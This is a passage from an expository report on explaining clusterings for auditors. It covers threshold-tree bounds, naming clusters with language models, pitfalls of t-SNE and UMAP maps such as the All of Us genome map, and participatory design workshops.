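Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, show that this can fail badly even when the tree looks accurate. Imagine two clusters of 500 items each, side by side, and a third cluster of only two items far above them, one over each large cluster. An ordinary tree first separates left from right because that sorts the most items, but this also splits the distant pair. If the tree may have only three end points, one for each cluster, it can isolate one of the pair but must group the other with a large cluster.

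The tree puts 1,001 of the 1,002 items in the right place, but the clustering it describes is terrible and gets worse without limit as the pair moves farther away. *ExplainCC* (2026) finds the same problem in correlation clustering, a method that groups items according to which pairs are similar. Combining the best possible clustering with the most accurate possible tree can still give a poor result. So an auditor should not accept 99.9% accuracy as proof that a tree describes the clusters well, because the one misplaced item may be the one that matters.

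### Building clusters from rules

Dasgupta and colleagues propose making the tree the clustering itself. In their threshold tree, every branch asks about one input variable, such as "three years or less?", and each of the k end points is a cluster. A tree with k clusters needs k − 1 questions, so the path to any cluster contains at most k − 1 conditions. Their algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization, works as follows:

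1. Run k-means or a similar method to find k centres, and record which centre is nearest to each item.
2. Consider every question that leaves at least one centre on each side. An item counts as a mistake if the question separates it from its own centre.
3. Choose the question with the fewest mistakes and ignore those items when choosing later questions.
4. Repeat on each side until every group contains exactly one centre.

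The items that the algorithm ignored in step 3 end up in whichever cluster the questions lead to. In the example with the distant pair, the algorithm first uses a question that separates the pair from everything else, because that question causes no mistakes.

The explanation is now faithful by design, because the rule is how the model sorts items. But the clusters may be looser than k-means would make them. Suppose a bank records each customer's years of membership and number of products:

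| Customer | Years | Products |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 3 |
| F | 5 | 5 |

The best clustering into two groups puts A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other, with a total squared distance of about 10.7. No single question about years or products produces this split. Asking "Three years or less?" puts D with A, B and C and raises the total to 17. The other possible questions do no better, so the best tree's total is about 1.6 times that of the best clustering.

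### The price of explainability

The price of explainability is the largest possible ratio, over all data sets, of the cost of the best threshold tree to the cost of the best unrestricted clustering. It depends on how one measures cost. K-means adds up the squared distance of each item from its cluster's average, while k-medians adds up the absolute differences from the cluster's median on each variable, so distant items count for less than in k-means.

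| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than, for two clusters | 2 | 4 |
| Never more than, for k clusters (2020) | Proportional to k | Proportional to k² |
| Never more than, for k clusters (best known) | 1 + H(k − 1) | Proportional to k ln ln k |
| At least, on some data sets | About ln k | Proportional to k |

The first two rows come from Dasgupta and colleagues, and the last two from *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023). H(k − 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/(k − 1). With ten clusters, the k-medians bound is about 3.8.

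Gupta and colleagues reach this bound with an algorithm that picks its questions at random from those that separate at least two centres. A simplified case shows where the sum comes from. An item is at distance 1 from its own centre, and the other k − 1 centres are all at a large distance D, each in a different direction. Each random question separates the item from one of the remaining centres, more likely a distant one than its own. When m distant centres remain, the chance that the item is separated from its own centre is about 1/(mD). If that happens, the item ends up about D from the centre it is assigned to, so each round adds about 1/m to the expected distance. Adding the rounds from m = k − 1 down to m = 1 gives H(k − 1), and adding the original distance of 1 gives the full formula. The hard part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement is worse.

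For k-medians, the question is nearly settled because the upper and lower bounds almost match. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports that an AI research agent proved that an algorithm can achieve the same bound without random choices if the number of clusters or the number of variables is fixed. For k-means, there is still a small gap, a factor of ln ln k, which is only about 1.5 for a hundred clusters. *SpEx* (2025) gives the same k-means bounds as Gupta and colleagues.

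These are worst cases, and trees usually do better on real data. Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering Beyond Worst-Case Guarantees*, cite earlier experiments in which the ratio of the tree's error to that of the unrestricted clustering was close to 1 on several real data sets. They also prove a bound on this ratio for k-medians that approaches 1 as the clusters become better separated. The bound depends on whether every pair of clusters is clearly separated by at least one input variable, relative to how much that variable varies. Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, prove new k-medians bounds for data in which extreme values are rare, and call the worst-case guarantees notoriously pessimistic in practice. A developer doesn't have to rely on either kind of bound, and can compute and report the errors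 of both the tree and k-means on the data at hand.

A tree can produce clusters nearly as good as the unrestricted algorithm's and still not explain them usefully. With 20 clusters, the path to one of them may contain 19 conditions. If the algorithm works on learned representations, a condition may be that dimension 37 is below 0.4, which is faithful but doesn't help anyone understand the cluster. Behringer and colleagues also object that a tree explains why one item is in a cluster without characterising the cluster as a whole, which doesn't suit an expert with millions of items.

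For a new system with readable input variables, I expect a threshold tree to be the better choice for oversight whenever it groups the data almost as well as an unrestricted clustering. Auditors rarely get to make that choice because they usually arrive after someone has built the clustering. They need a description of the existing clusters and a count of the errors in that description.

### Names and summaries

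A name is the shortest description of a cluster and often the only one a reader remembers. For collections of text, software traditionally named each cluster with a list of words that are common in it and rare in the others. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares such lists with names from a language model. One list for a cluster of astrophysics papers begins "solar wind, magnetosphere, interplanetary magnetic", and ChatGPT turned it into "Magnetospheric physics".

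A written name is much easier to read than a word list, but it can lose information. One list begins "lens, microlensing, gravitational lens" and goes on to spiral galaxies and dark matter. ChatGPT named that cluster "Galactic Dynamics", which leaves out gravitational lenses, though many of the papers may be about them. Murray and colleagues found that the written names performed as well as the word lists, or nearly as well. So the gain is mainly in readability, and an auditor may want to see the list too.

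Language models usually describe a cluster from a sample, because processing all of its text may cost too much. *HERCULES* (2025), a tool for naming clusters within clusters, lets the developer send the model either the items closest to the centre or a random selection. For numerical data, the tool sends the average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation. The description also depends on the instructions given to the model. *Evalet* (2025) instructs it to write a name of at most ten words that reflects most of the group and distinguishes it from similar groups.

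A model needs examples from other clusters to identify what distinguishes one cluster. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), the model receives 15 posts from the middle of a cluster of student posts and five from other clusters. It writes one sentence on what the 15 share with student posts in general and another on how they differ from the five. Without the five posts for contrast, the summaries tend to become generic descriptions of student posts.

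Like a typical member, a sample from the middle of a cluster may not represent the rest of it. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a cluster from the five texts nearest the centroid, then has a language model check the summary against those same five texts. If the cluster contains 10,000 texts, the check doesn't test whether the summary fits the other 9,995.

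### How often are the names wrong?

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports one of the few tests with human raters. The researchers clustered posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled as harmful, and a language model named the clusters. Three annotators read ten posts from each of 31 clusters and rated the cluster's name from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 4.58, and 7.5% of the ratings fell below "appropriate".

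This is a good result, but an annotator cannot tell from ten posts whether a name fits the rest of the cluster, or whether it would fit another cluster just as well. Two clusters of rude posts were named "Idiot accusations" and "Stupidity mockery", and an annotator who approved one name would probably have approved the other for the same ten posts.

A specific name can help a non-specialist find a fault. Among the posts labelled as self-harm, one cluster was named "Slavery scars vs. Trump erasure". Its posts used an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back as political commentary. An auditor with no training in machine learning can see that these posts do not belong under self-harm.

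*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) reports much weaker results on a harder task, in which language models had to group errors in machine-written text and describe each group. On real data, descriptions by GPT-4o and Gemini scored 0.32 to 0.42 for consistency with the reference descriptions, compared with 0.62 to 0.71 on artificial data. These scores don't measure description quality alone, because the models had also formed the groups. On real data, their groups barely matched the reference groups, so even a perfect description of a group could have scored badly. Another language model did the scoring. Newer models may well do better at the task.

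An accurate name can also mislead. "Newer customers" accurately describes the lower half of an evenly spread set of customers, but it suggests a division that isn't in the data. "Short, disjointed answers" suggests that the applicants are at fault, when the cause may be the transcription software.

Coverage and separation error can be measured for names as well as rules. An auditor can give someone a name and a mixed pile of items, ask which items the name fits, and count the members they miss and the outsiders they include. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) describes a similar test with a language model as the reader, and finds that names that are too similar lead to wrong matches. It also reports that naming varies from run to run, so an auditor who repeats the process may get new names for unchanged clusters. The audit record should therefore include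 the sample, the instructions and the model version behind each name.

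## What do readers get wrong in two-dimensional maps of data?

Rules and names describe one cluster at a time, while a projection shows every item at once as a scatter of dots in which similar items tend to be close together. Readers can see groups in it without training. But people learn to read maps from geography, where distance, area and empty space all have meaning, and these features may mean nothing in the two most popular kinds of projection for showing clusters.

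### What each method tries to preserve

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the direction in which the items vary most as the first axis of the map. The second axis is the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to the first.

Customers A to F from the previous section show what this can lose. If PCA reduces their two variables, years of membership and number of products, to one axis, that axis is years plus products. A scores 2, B and C score 4, D and E score 8, and F scores 10. The axis keeps 75% of the variation, but B and C share a spot, although B has one year and three products while C has three years and one product. PCA can hide a difference like this one, but unless somebody stretches the axes, it never places two items farther apart on the map than they are in the data.

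t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) gives up on most distances and concentrates on neighbours:

1. It converts the distances between items into similarity scores, which are high for an item's nearest neighbours and close to zero for everything else. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count.
2. It places all the items on a blank map and computes similarity scores from their distances there.
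3. It moves the items to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of scores, and repeats this until the map stops improving.

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) links each item to a set number of its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. It then pulls linked items together and pushes other items apart until the map settles. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that t-SNE also balances attraction against repulsion, but UMAP's attraction is stronger. So UMAP's groups are more compact, with more empty space around them.

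### Why distance, size and gaps can mislead

Suppose six customers have been with a bank for 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 years, and a method maps them using each customer's two nearest neighbours, which are always the other two members of the same trio. If the upper trio had been with the bank for 30, 31 and 32 years instead, every customer would still have the same neighbours, so the method would probably not draw the trios much farther apart. The neighbours would also be the same if the upper trio were at 30, 35 and 40 years. Both t-SNE and UMAP measure closeness relative to an item's own surroundings, so this looser trio could look as compact as the lower one.

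Gaps are harder to interpret because some exist in the data. An item halfway between two groups may have neighbours in both, but the map can show it in only one place. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 3,450 human genomes from 26 populations and warn that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one group rather than between the two. If this happens to many people, the map shows a continuous spread as separate groups.

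PCA showed a more continuous structure in the same genomes, but its first two axes captured only 5.8% of the variation. Some people who overlapped with others on the two-dimensional map were clearly separate from them on the third axis.

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier evaluations to find which methods suit which tasks. The table below draws on its results and on the geometry of PCA.

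| What a reader might conclude | On a PCA map | On a t-SNE or UMAP map |
|---|---|---|
| "These two items are close, so they are similar" | Doubtful if the two axes capture little of the variation | Usually right |
| "These items form a separate group" | Right if there is a clear gap, but the map may hide other groups | Often right, but the gap can be false |
| "These two groups are far apart, so they are very different" | Usually right | Unsupported |
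| "This group is spread out, so its members vary a lot" | Usually right | Unsupported |

### The All of Us map

All of Us is a research programme that aims to collect health data from at least a million people in the United States. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes a release of 245,388 genomes. One of its figures is a UMAP map of the genomes, which the team first condensed with PCA. Each dot's colour shows the participant's self-reported race.

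*Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (Simply Statistics, 2024) describes a map of genetic data with distinct clusters that appeared to match racial and ethnic groups. A reader could easily conclude that people fall into a few clearly separated genetic types, and that these types are what we call races.

The map was partly right. UMAP generally places people near others with similar genomes, and self-reported race does correlate with genetic ancestry. But the gaps on the map are misleading. In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) point out that ancestry mixes by simple addition, so a mixed population falls between its parent populations in the data. UMAP favours preserving local neighbourhoods over this larger pattern and can exaggerate differences.

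Gouveia and colleagues reanalysed about two million genetic variants from 230,016 unrelated participants, using PCA and other standard methods from population genetics. They found gradients rather than separate clusters. Participants who identified as Black or African American were spread along a line between African and European ancestry. Hispanic or Latino participants filled nearly the whole triangle between African, European and Native American ancestry.

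They also found that 93.4% of the genetic variation was within racial and ethnic groups. This figure alone doesn't rule out clusters, because small differences in many variants can add up to a clear separation. The people who fall between the groups are better evidence against clusters. PCA can hide gaps, but the team examined five axes and also estimated each person's mix of ancestries by another method. Hispanic or Latino participants averaged 50% European ancestry, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so ancestry varied widely within a group that has a single colour on a map.

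Critics worried about how the public would interpret the All of Us UMAP figure. Kozlov (2024), in *'All of Us' genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*, quotes the geneticist Ewan Birney, who expected many people to see it as support for the view that race closely matches genetics. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) reports that people did circulate it online to support scientific racism. Yudell and Hammonds (2024), in *What it means to abandon race in science*, describe a different objection, to using racial categories to represent genetic diversity at all, which would still apply if PCA replaced UMAP.

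Alexander Bick, one of the paper's lead researchers, conceded to Kozlov that the figure fell short of its goal but defended the analysis. Another panel of the same figure showed the information that corrects the map, which is each participant's mix of ancestries.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) argue that two-dimensional maps of single-cell data make sense. They are responding to another paper's claim that t-SNE and UMAP maps of single cells are as arbitrary as forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, add that maps have helped researchers notice duplicated samples, wrong labels and an unexpected cluster of retracted papers. They also point out that clustering attracts less criticism than mapping, even though it forces every item into a category, which is arguably a larger distortion.

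These are good reasons to use a map to find things worth checking, but not to use it to confirm them. De Bodt and colleagues say that a two-dimensional map should not be used to support definitive claims about the data. They ask for particular care with maps of human genomes, which can fuel contentious public debates.

### How people read the maps

Researchers have rarely tested how people read these maps, and de Bodt and colleagues cite only a few studies. In one of them, from 2012, Lewis and colleagues found that novices preferred gradual, continuous structures, while experts preferred either gradual or clustered structures depending on the data. In 2025 Doh and colleagues found that people prefer to use maps that catch the eye, and that clear separation between classes influences whether a map does.

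The two findings about non-specialists may not conflict, because a reader's preference for one map over another doesn't show what they would conclude from either. Someone who prefers gradual maps may still believe the gaps are real when a colleague shows them a map full of islands.

Jeon and colleagues report that participants in a 2021 study by Xia and colleagues identified clusters best on t-SNE and UMAP maps but compared the distances between clusters more accurately on maps made with methods such as PCA. So a map that helps people find groups can be the wrong one for judging how different the groups are.

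Published research shows how scientists use maps. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted citations of projection methods in 21,249 papers from outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. They then read 71 papers closely: 20 each from biology and chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics.

| What the 71 papers used the map for | Share of papers |
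|---|---|
| Comparing several clusters | 65% |
| Giving meaning to regions or axes of the map | 48% |
| Relating the map to another variable, often by colour | 41% |
| Describing a single cluster | 32% |
| Describing a single item | 13% |
| Describing several individual items | 11% |
| Describing outliers | 7% |

t-SNE and UMAP are often poorly suited to the most common use of these maps. Cashman and colleagues also found that researchers often treated visible separation as an informal statistical test. In one paper, physicists measured honey with an electronic tongue and took the separate groups on a PCA map as confirmation that the device could identify which flowers the honey came from. PCA doesn't create gaps that aren't in the data, so the groups probably were separate in those measurements. But there were only 41 samples, and the map can't show whether a new jar would fall in the right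 group.

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Researchers mostly chose suitable methods for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but did so much less often for comparing distances or densities. In 44% of the papers, they gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues counted a misuse whenever the method did not suit the task, without establishing that the conclusion was false, so some of these misuses may not have led to errors.

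The team also interviewed 12 practitioners. Three said they used UMAP partly because reviewers might criticise a less familiar method. Five had trouble choosing a final map because the results varied so much with the settings. The same pattern of misuse appeared in papers published after two influential guides had warned against it. If written warnings have done little to help researchers who make these maps, a warning in a caption probably won't do much to help a compliance officer who is seeing one for the first time.

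### Maps that show their own uncertainty

t-SNE and UMAP involve chance, so the same data and settings can produce different maps. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 data sets. Some maps barely changed, while for one data set the number of apparent clusters differed from run to run. The team proposes showing an ensemble, meaning a whole collection of maps, in one of five ways:

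- a single map of each item's median position, with colours for how much the item moves between runs
- several maps side by side, ranging from the one most like a chosen reference map to the one least like it
- an ellipse around each item that covers most of its positions
- lines that trace each item's movement from one run to the next
- a density map that combines the positions from all the runs

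Side-by-side maps are probably the easiest for a non-specialist to understand, because anyone can see that one map has three groups of points and another has five. Ellipses are better for marking which items are uncertain, but the reader has to know what an ellipse stands for.

Getting similar maps from repeated runs can also give false reassurance. When the team ran UMAP on random data from a single bell-shaped cloud, it produced almost the same map every time, with denser and emptier areas that meant nothing. To counter this, they add a little random noise to the data, or leave out some items, before each run. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patterns without greatly affecting the map's quality on average.

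*When One Point Is Not Enough* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) also offers a method for items that belong in two places, such as the word "jaguar", which belongs with both big cats and luxury cars. The method takes the network of neighbours that UMAP builds and removes links that have little influence on its overall structure. It then finds items that connect otherwise separate neighbourhoods and draws a copy of each in every neighbourhood it belongs to. In a map of house-number images, a 1 that a classifier had mistaken for a 7 originally appeared only among the sevens. After the method was applied, it also appeared among the ones, which makes the mistake easier to understand.

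Splitting would probably not have fixed the All of Us map. A person of mixed ancestry whose closest genetic neighbours are thousands of people with a similar mix doesn't connect two separate neighbourhoods, so they would still appear as one dot. Splitting also introduces a new error, because a reader who counts dots will count some items twice.

The interactive tools that de Bodt and colleagues describe also link a map back to the original records. Users can point at a dot to see its details, select a group to get a summary, or recolour the map by any recorded variable. Recolouring could be especially useful for oversight. If a hospital's map of scans has two islands, and recolouring shows that each contains only scans from a different machine, a safety officer can see that the islands may have nothing to do with disease. De Bodt and colleagues also mention that a strangely elongated shape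 can appear because somebody left the sample numbers in the data by mistake.

There is little evidence that any of this helps non-specialists. Nylund and colleagues leave it to future research to determine which display works best for readers, while van der Hoorn and colleagues support their method with examples and numerical measures. A test of an uncertainty overlay at a natural history institution, described in the next section, comes closer to providing such evidence. Until there are more such tests, linking the map back to the records seems the safest choice, because it lets people check the map against something they already understand.

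### What an auditor should ask

An auditor can question a map without knowing how to make one. The auditor should first request a record of how the developer made it. The record should give the method and software version, the number of neighbours or the perplexity, the similarity measure, and any earlier step that condensed the data. The auditor should also ask how many other maps the developer tried, because a map chosen from 50 for having the clearest groups is much weaker evidence than the only map anyone made.

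The auditor should ask for repeated runs, with different random starts and with slightly altered data. Islands of points that vanish between runs are not worth reporting as findings, and even those that persist may be artefacts, because maps of random data can also show islands. To check for this, the developer can shuffle the values of each input variable separately among the items and map the result. If the map of shuffled data has similar islands, those in the real map are not evidence of groups.

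The most important question is whether the groups exist in the original data. The developer should look for clusters there, or in a condensed version with many more than two dimensions, because a clustering algorithm run on the map will pick up the map's distortions. If a developer clusters the dots on a map and then colours them by cluster, the colours will match the visible groups whatever the data are like, because both come from the map. The auditor should always ask where the colours came from. In the All of Us map they came from a questionnaire, so they were at least independent of the map.

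One number can help an auditor who has no time for a full reanalysis. For a PCA map, it is the share of the variation that the two axes capture. For a t-SNE or UMAP map, it is the share of each item's nearest neighbours in the data that are still its neighbours on the map. An item that keeps seven of its ten nearest neighbours scores 70%. This score has no pass mark, and a high score supports only claims about neighbours. For a claim about a gap between groups, the developer should measure the distances between the groups in the original data and count the items that lie between them. The same checks apply to maps of sparse-autoencoder features, where the original data are lists of numbers that the auditor can't read directly.

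## What does participatory design add to explanations of clusters?

In participatory design, the people who will use a system or be affected by it help design it. A developer working alone can measure how many of a cluster's members a rule covers, or how many neighbours a map preserves, but can't easily predict how a curator or a compliance officer will interpret the result. In a co-design workshop, the developer can watch them interpret it.

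### A cluster map of research projects

*Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization* (Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-year project at a large natural history institution whose departments rarely shared knowledge. The team wanted to show staff which research projects had themes in common, so that people in different departments might work together. Their software scored each project's abstract by topic, used k-means to group projects with similar scores, and used a projection to plot them as coloured dots.

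The team had followed a conventional user-centred process. It held workshops about the data, studied how staff worked, drew paper prototypes and interviewed employees. The interviews convinced the team that the institution needed a map of similar projects. But when staff saw the first working version, more than halfway through the project, they struggled to interpret it. Their readings tended to confirm what they already believed about the institution. They also thought the map showed things as they are, though the team had meant it to suggest who might cooperate.

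Interviews about needs are poorly suited to finding this kind of problem, because people can't say how they will misread a display they have never used. *A Multiplexing Design Space* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with domain experts, who knew too little about visualization to state their requirements easily, so the researchers designed the displays with them.

After the first demonstration at the natural history institution exposed the problem, the team held a workshop to find out why it arose and whether explanations would help.

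### The four overlays

The team printed four explanations on transparent sheets, which participants could lay over the map one at a time or in a stack:

- project words, the five words from each project's abstract that did most to determine its position
- cluster words, the most influential topics in each cluster
- cluster regions, a coloured shape around each k-means cluster
- uncertainty, a grey relief map of how well each project fits its cluster

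*Towards Supporting Interpretability of Clustering Results with Uncertainty Visualization* (Kinkeldey, Korjakow and Benjamin, 2019) explains that the uncertainty overlay shows how far each project is from its cluster's centroid, measured using the full list of topic scores and not the distances on the map. Projects close to the centroid sit on light-coloured hills, and projects far from it sit in dark basins. The software also moves the dots onto a regular grid, keeping the overall arrangement as far as possible. This loses their exact positions but makes room for the relief and removes the gaps that readers of t-SNE maps are prone to over-interpret.

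In one example, two projects lay in a basin of the green cluster. The two had almost identical main topics, but these did not overlap with the cluster's. Someone who knows the subjects can judge whether the topics are still related to the cluster's or the projects don't belong in it.

### The workshop

Six employees took part for three hours. They worked in areas such as research, exhibition design and science communication, and the team put them in three pairs so that they would discuss their reasoning. Each pair got a card showing the numbers of 81 projects on a 9 by 9 grid, a book with the title and abstract of each project, and the four overlays. The team used only physical materials, to keep the conversation away from buttons and menus. The workshop had four phases:

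1. **Application.** The pairs used the overlays for six open-ended tasks, such as locating two projects and saying what they could find out about them.
2. **Enactment.** They read descriptions of two projects that were missing from the grid and decided where to put them, which meant doing the software's job by hand.
3. **Reification.** They built a model of research at their institution from materials such as clay, string and pins.
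4. **Reflection.** They swapped models and added two more projects to another pair's model.

The last two phases revealed participants' beliefs about the institution, regardless of the software. One pair decided within ten seconds to rebuild the organizational chart. Another pair separated past, ongoing and future research, and remarked that the hierarchy could have been "a black box". The team had planned to colour the projects by organizational hierarchy, but realized this might get in the way of thinking about the data.

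### How participants made sense of the overlays

Three researchers then sorted the participants' remarks and actions into three "explanation strategies", a concept they adapted from the philosopher of technology Christoph Hubig. A strategy is the kind of background a person draws on to interpret a display.

| Strategy | What the person relies on | A participant's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigmatic | Practical experience of how to get things done | A project fits its cluster because "there are two words fitting together" |
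| Conceptual | A new idea that the display prompts | "Here [the algorithm] is not so sure" |
| Presuppositional | Firm beliefs about the workplace | "We don't do any work with that research department" |

Participants mostly used the word lists to finish the tasks, matching a project's words to its cluster's words and moving on. One participant thought the software's words were worse than the ones the pair had highlighted, but still solved the task. Another objected to seeing "zoology" in two clusters because it was too large a topic at the institution. Zoology is a department there, but the software had treated it like any other word in the abstracts.

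The coloured regions led participants to look for departments and hierarchies. One decided the green cluster was geological. Another wondered whether the red cluster was research and the green one research results. The algorithm had used only the wording of the abstracts, not departments or stages of research.

The uncertainty overlay got participants to question the algorithm, although it was not the overlay they used most. One participant noticed that a project could fit its cluster badly even though its words matched the cluster's. Another saw that the areas between the red and blue clusters were always uncertain. With the other overlays, participants had mostly talked about the tasks or the institution.

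However, two of the three pairs partly misread it. They took the light areas to mark projects that dominated their cluster, with "the rest" following. A project near the centroid is typical of its cluster, but k-means doesn't build a cluster around a leading project.

The remark that the algorithm is "not so sure" isn't quite right either, because the overlay shows how well an item fits its cluster, not how close the choice between clusters was. Suppose a bank's two clusters have centroids at 2 and 11 years of membership. A customer of 6 years is almost equally far from both (4 and 5 years), while a customer of 20 years is much closer to the upper one (9 years versus 18). The overlay would still put the 20-year customer in the deeper basin, because that customer is farther from their own centroid. Kinkeldey and colleagues mention the silhouette score as a possible alternative. It compares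 an item's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the next nearest one, so it would reverse the ranking of these two customers.

They list other limits too. Two projects at the same height may have completely different topics, just as customers of 1 year and 3 years are equally far from a centroid at 2 years. The ground between projects is a smooth guess that represents no data.

Kinkeldey and colleagues expected the overlay to increase trust in the system. The workshop didn't measure trust, but participants' remarks suggest that the overlay made them more critical, which is probably more useful to an overseer. Their criticism would be more useful still if they questioned the right projects, but the workshop didn't test whether they did.

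The team had also predicted which strategies each overlay would bring out. By its own later classification, only the prediction for the project words was correct. This is a reason to doubt that designers can foresee how staff will read a display, though the test wasn't rigorous, because the categories overlap and the same people made the predictions and did the classifying.

### Police analysts, biologists and sales staff

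The institution's staff could not change the clusters, but three other teams built tools that let professionals do so. *Making Machine Intelligence Less Scary for Criminal Analysts* (Jentner, Sacha and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool designed for police analysts who compare crime reports, mostly of burglaries. *Geono-Cluster* (Saket, Das and colleagues, 2019) describes one developed with biologists who study genetic variants linked to disease. *UX Challenges in Implementing an Interactive B2B Customer Segmentation Tool* (Raees, Khan and Papangelis, 2025) describes one developed with sales staff at Sappi, a pulp and paper manufacturer that sponsored the research.

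| Study | Who took part | What they could change | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | Six staff in one workshop | Nothing in the clustering, but they could combine overlays and build their own models | Remarks and actions, sorted by strategy |
| Jentner and colleagues | One police officer closely involved over two years, with feedback from several forces | The weight of each term, the projection, the clustering method and the number of clusters | Comments from experts and observations of use |
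| Saket and colleagues | Two biologists in the design discussions and six others in the test | The clusters themselves, by merging, splitting or dragging, and the weight of each input variable | Thinking aloud and interviews |
| Raees and colleagues | Seven sales and marketing managers, then seven other people, some of them technical | The number and names of clusters, and later the input variables and the placement of single customers | Self-ratings from 1 to 5 and interviews |

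None of the four teams measured whether participants understood the clusters correctly.

The police study gives the most detail about what frightened people and what helped. An early version showed many small maps made with different settings, which only added confusion. A later version had one main map but still asked users to enter technical settings, and one of them said, "Your clustering scares me to death!" Jentner and colleagues renamed the buttons to describe the results users could expect, so t-SNE became "neighbors" and k-means became "non-overlap". They replaced the technical settings with a single slider for more or fewer clusters. They also stopped the software from re-clustering automatically, so that users could watch the dots move before the colours changed. Even so, users did most of their work in a table that resembled their old spreadsheets.

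These changes made the tool less intimidating, but the analysts were unlikely to notice one remaining weakness. The software looks for clusters on the two-dimensional map, so the map's distortions can affect the clusters. Users could partly check for this by switching projections and seeing whether a cluster stayed together. But users who don't know about the problem won't ask for a solution, so their feedback is much better at finding what confuses them than at finding errors in a display they find clear.

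People who are offered a choice of clusterings still need a way to choose between them. In *Comparing Native and Non-native English Speakers' Behaviors in Collaborative Writing* (2025), communication researchers could switch between the results of two clustering methods. The results differed even with the same number of clusters, and the researchers were not sure which to trust more.

All six biologists who tried Geono-Cluster found it easy to use, though two could not immediately see why it recommended particular clusterings. When a user rearranges the clusters, the software treats the new arrangement as the correct answer and ranks other clusterings by how well they reproduce it. If none comes close, it shows the nearest match without explaining the conflict. One biologist kept adjusting the clusters until the output matched his own view of the data. Saket and colleagues present this control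 as a strength, and it may well be for someone exploring a hypothesis. But the final match doesn't show that the biologist's view was right, because the software was searching for clusterings that agreed with it.

The second version of the sales tool had a feature that could reduce this problem. Users named each cluster before the algorithm ran and specified what the name meant, such as high profit and high volume. Naming a cluster in advance is effectively a prediction, which can turn out wrong. One participant expected high profits to distinguish one cluster, then concluded that other variables must have mattered too. Participants rated the naming step and the explanations 4.28 out of 5 for deepening their understanding. But they could also relabel any customer afterwards, and Raees and colleagues warn that users' background knowledge and personal biases can overshadow the model's results.

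Training in data science doesn't remove this freedom. In *Clustrophile 2*, Cavallo and Demiralp (2018) gave 12 data scientists the same records of people with Parkinson's disease and asked them to identify distinct types. Three participants chose three clusters, four chose four, and five chose five. One divided the patients largely by which side of the body the disease affected, and another by their main symptom. Half of the participants had a background in the disease, and they did not agree on the number of clusters either.

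A sales manager can reasonably reshape clusters until they are useful for selling, but an overseer who does the same is no longer checking the system the organization uses. Overseers should be able to rerun a clustering with different settings to see whether a result holds up, but they should keep the original clustering and judge that one.

### How strong is the case for participation?

The samples are small, and most participants were volunteers or people the researchers already worked with. That matters less for discovering a misreading than for estimating how common it is. If a third of an institution's staff share a misreading, six people chosen at random have a 91% chance of including at least one of them. If one in ten share it, the chance is 47%. A workshop of six is therefore fairly likely to find common misreadings but quite likely to miss rarer ones, even if everyone who misreads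 the display reveals it.

A more serious objection is that designers usually decide what participants can discuss. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects and argues that many such projects ask people for design input without letting them set the agenda. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) reports the criticism that recent efforts often consist of a single workshop or focus group about something the designers have already made. The natural history workshop partly fits this description, because the team chose the four overlays and the algorithm beforehand, although participants could build their own models of the institution.

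Participation can extend beyond interface design. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes one case in which researchers chose the AI methods alone and involved users only in designing the interfaces. But it also describes Wikinsert, a Wikipedia editing tool whose developers avoided building features nobody wanted because the people consulted rejected automation. *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026) recommends materials that participants can rearrange, because these let them propose relationships the researchers had not thought of.

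We also learn little about auditors from who takes part in these studies. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024), a survey of research on explanation displays, reports who takes part when researchers analyse what a display needs. Domain experts took part in 46.7% of the publications and people with machine-learning expertise in 33.3%. The survey's other two categories are interface designers and general participants, so auditors and overseers aren't counted separately.

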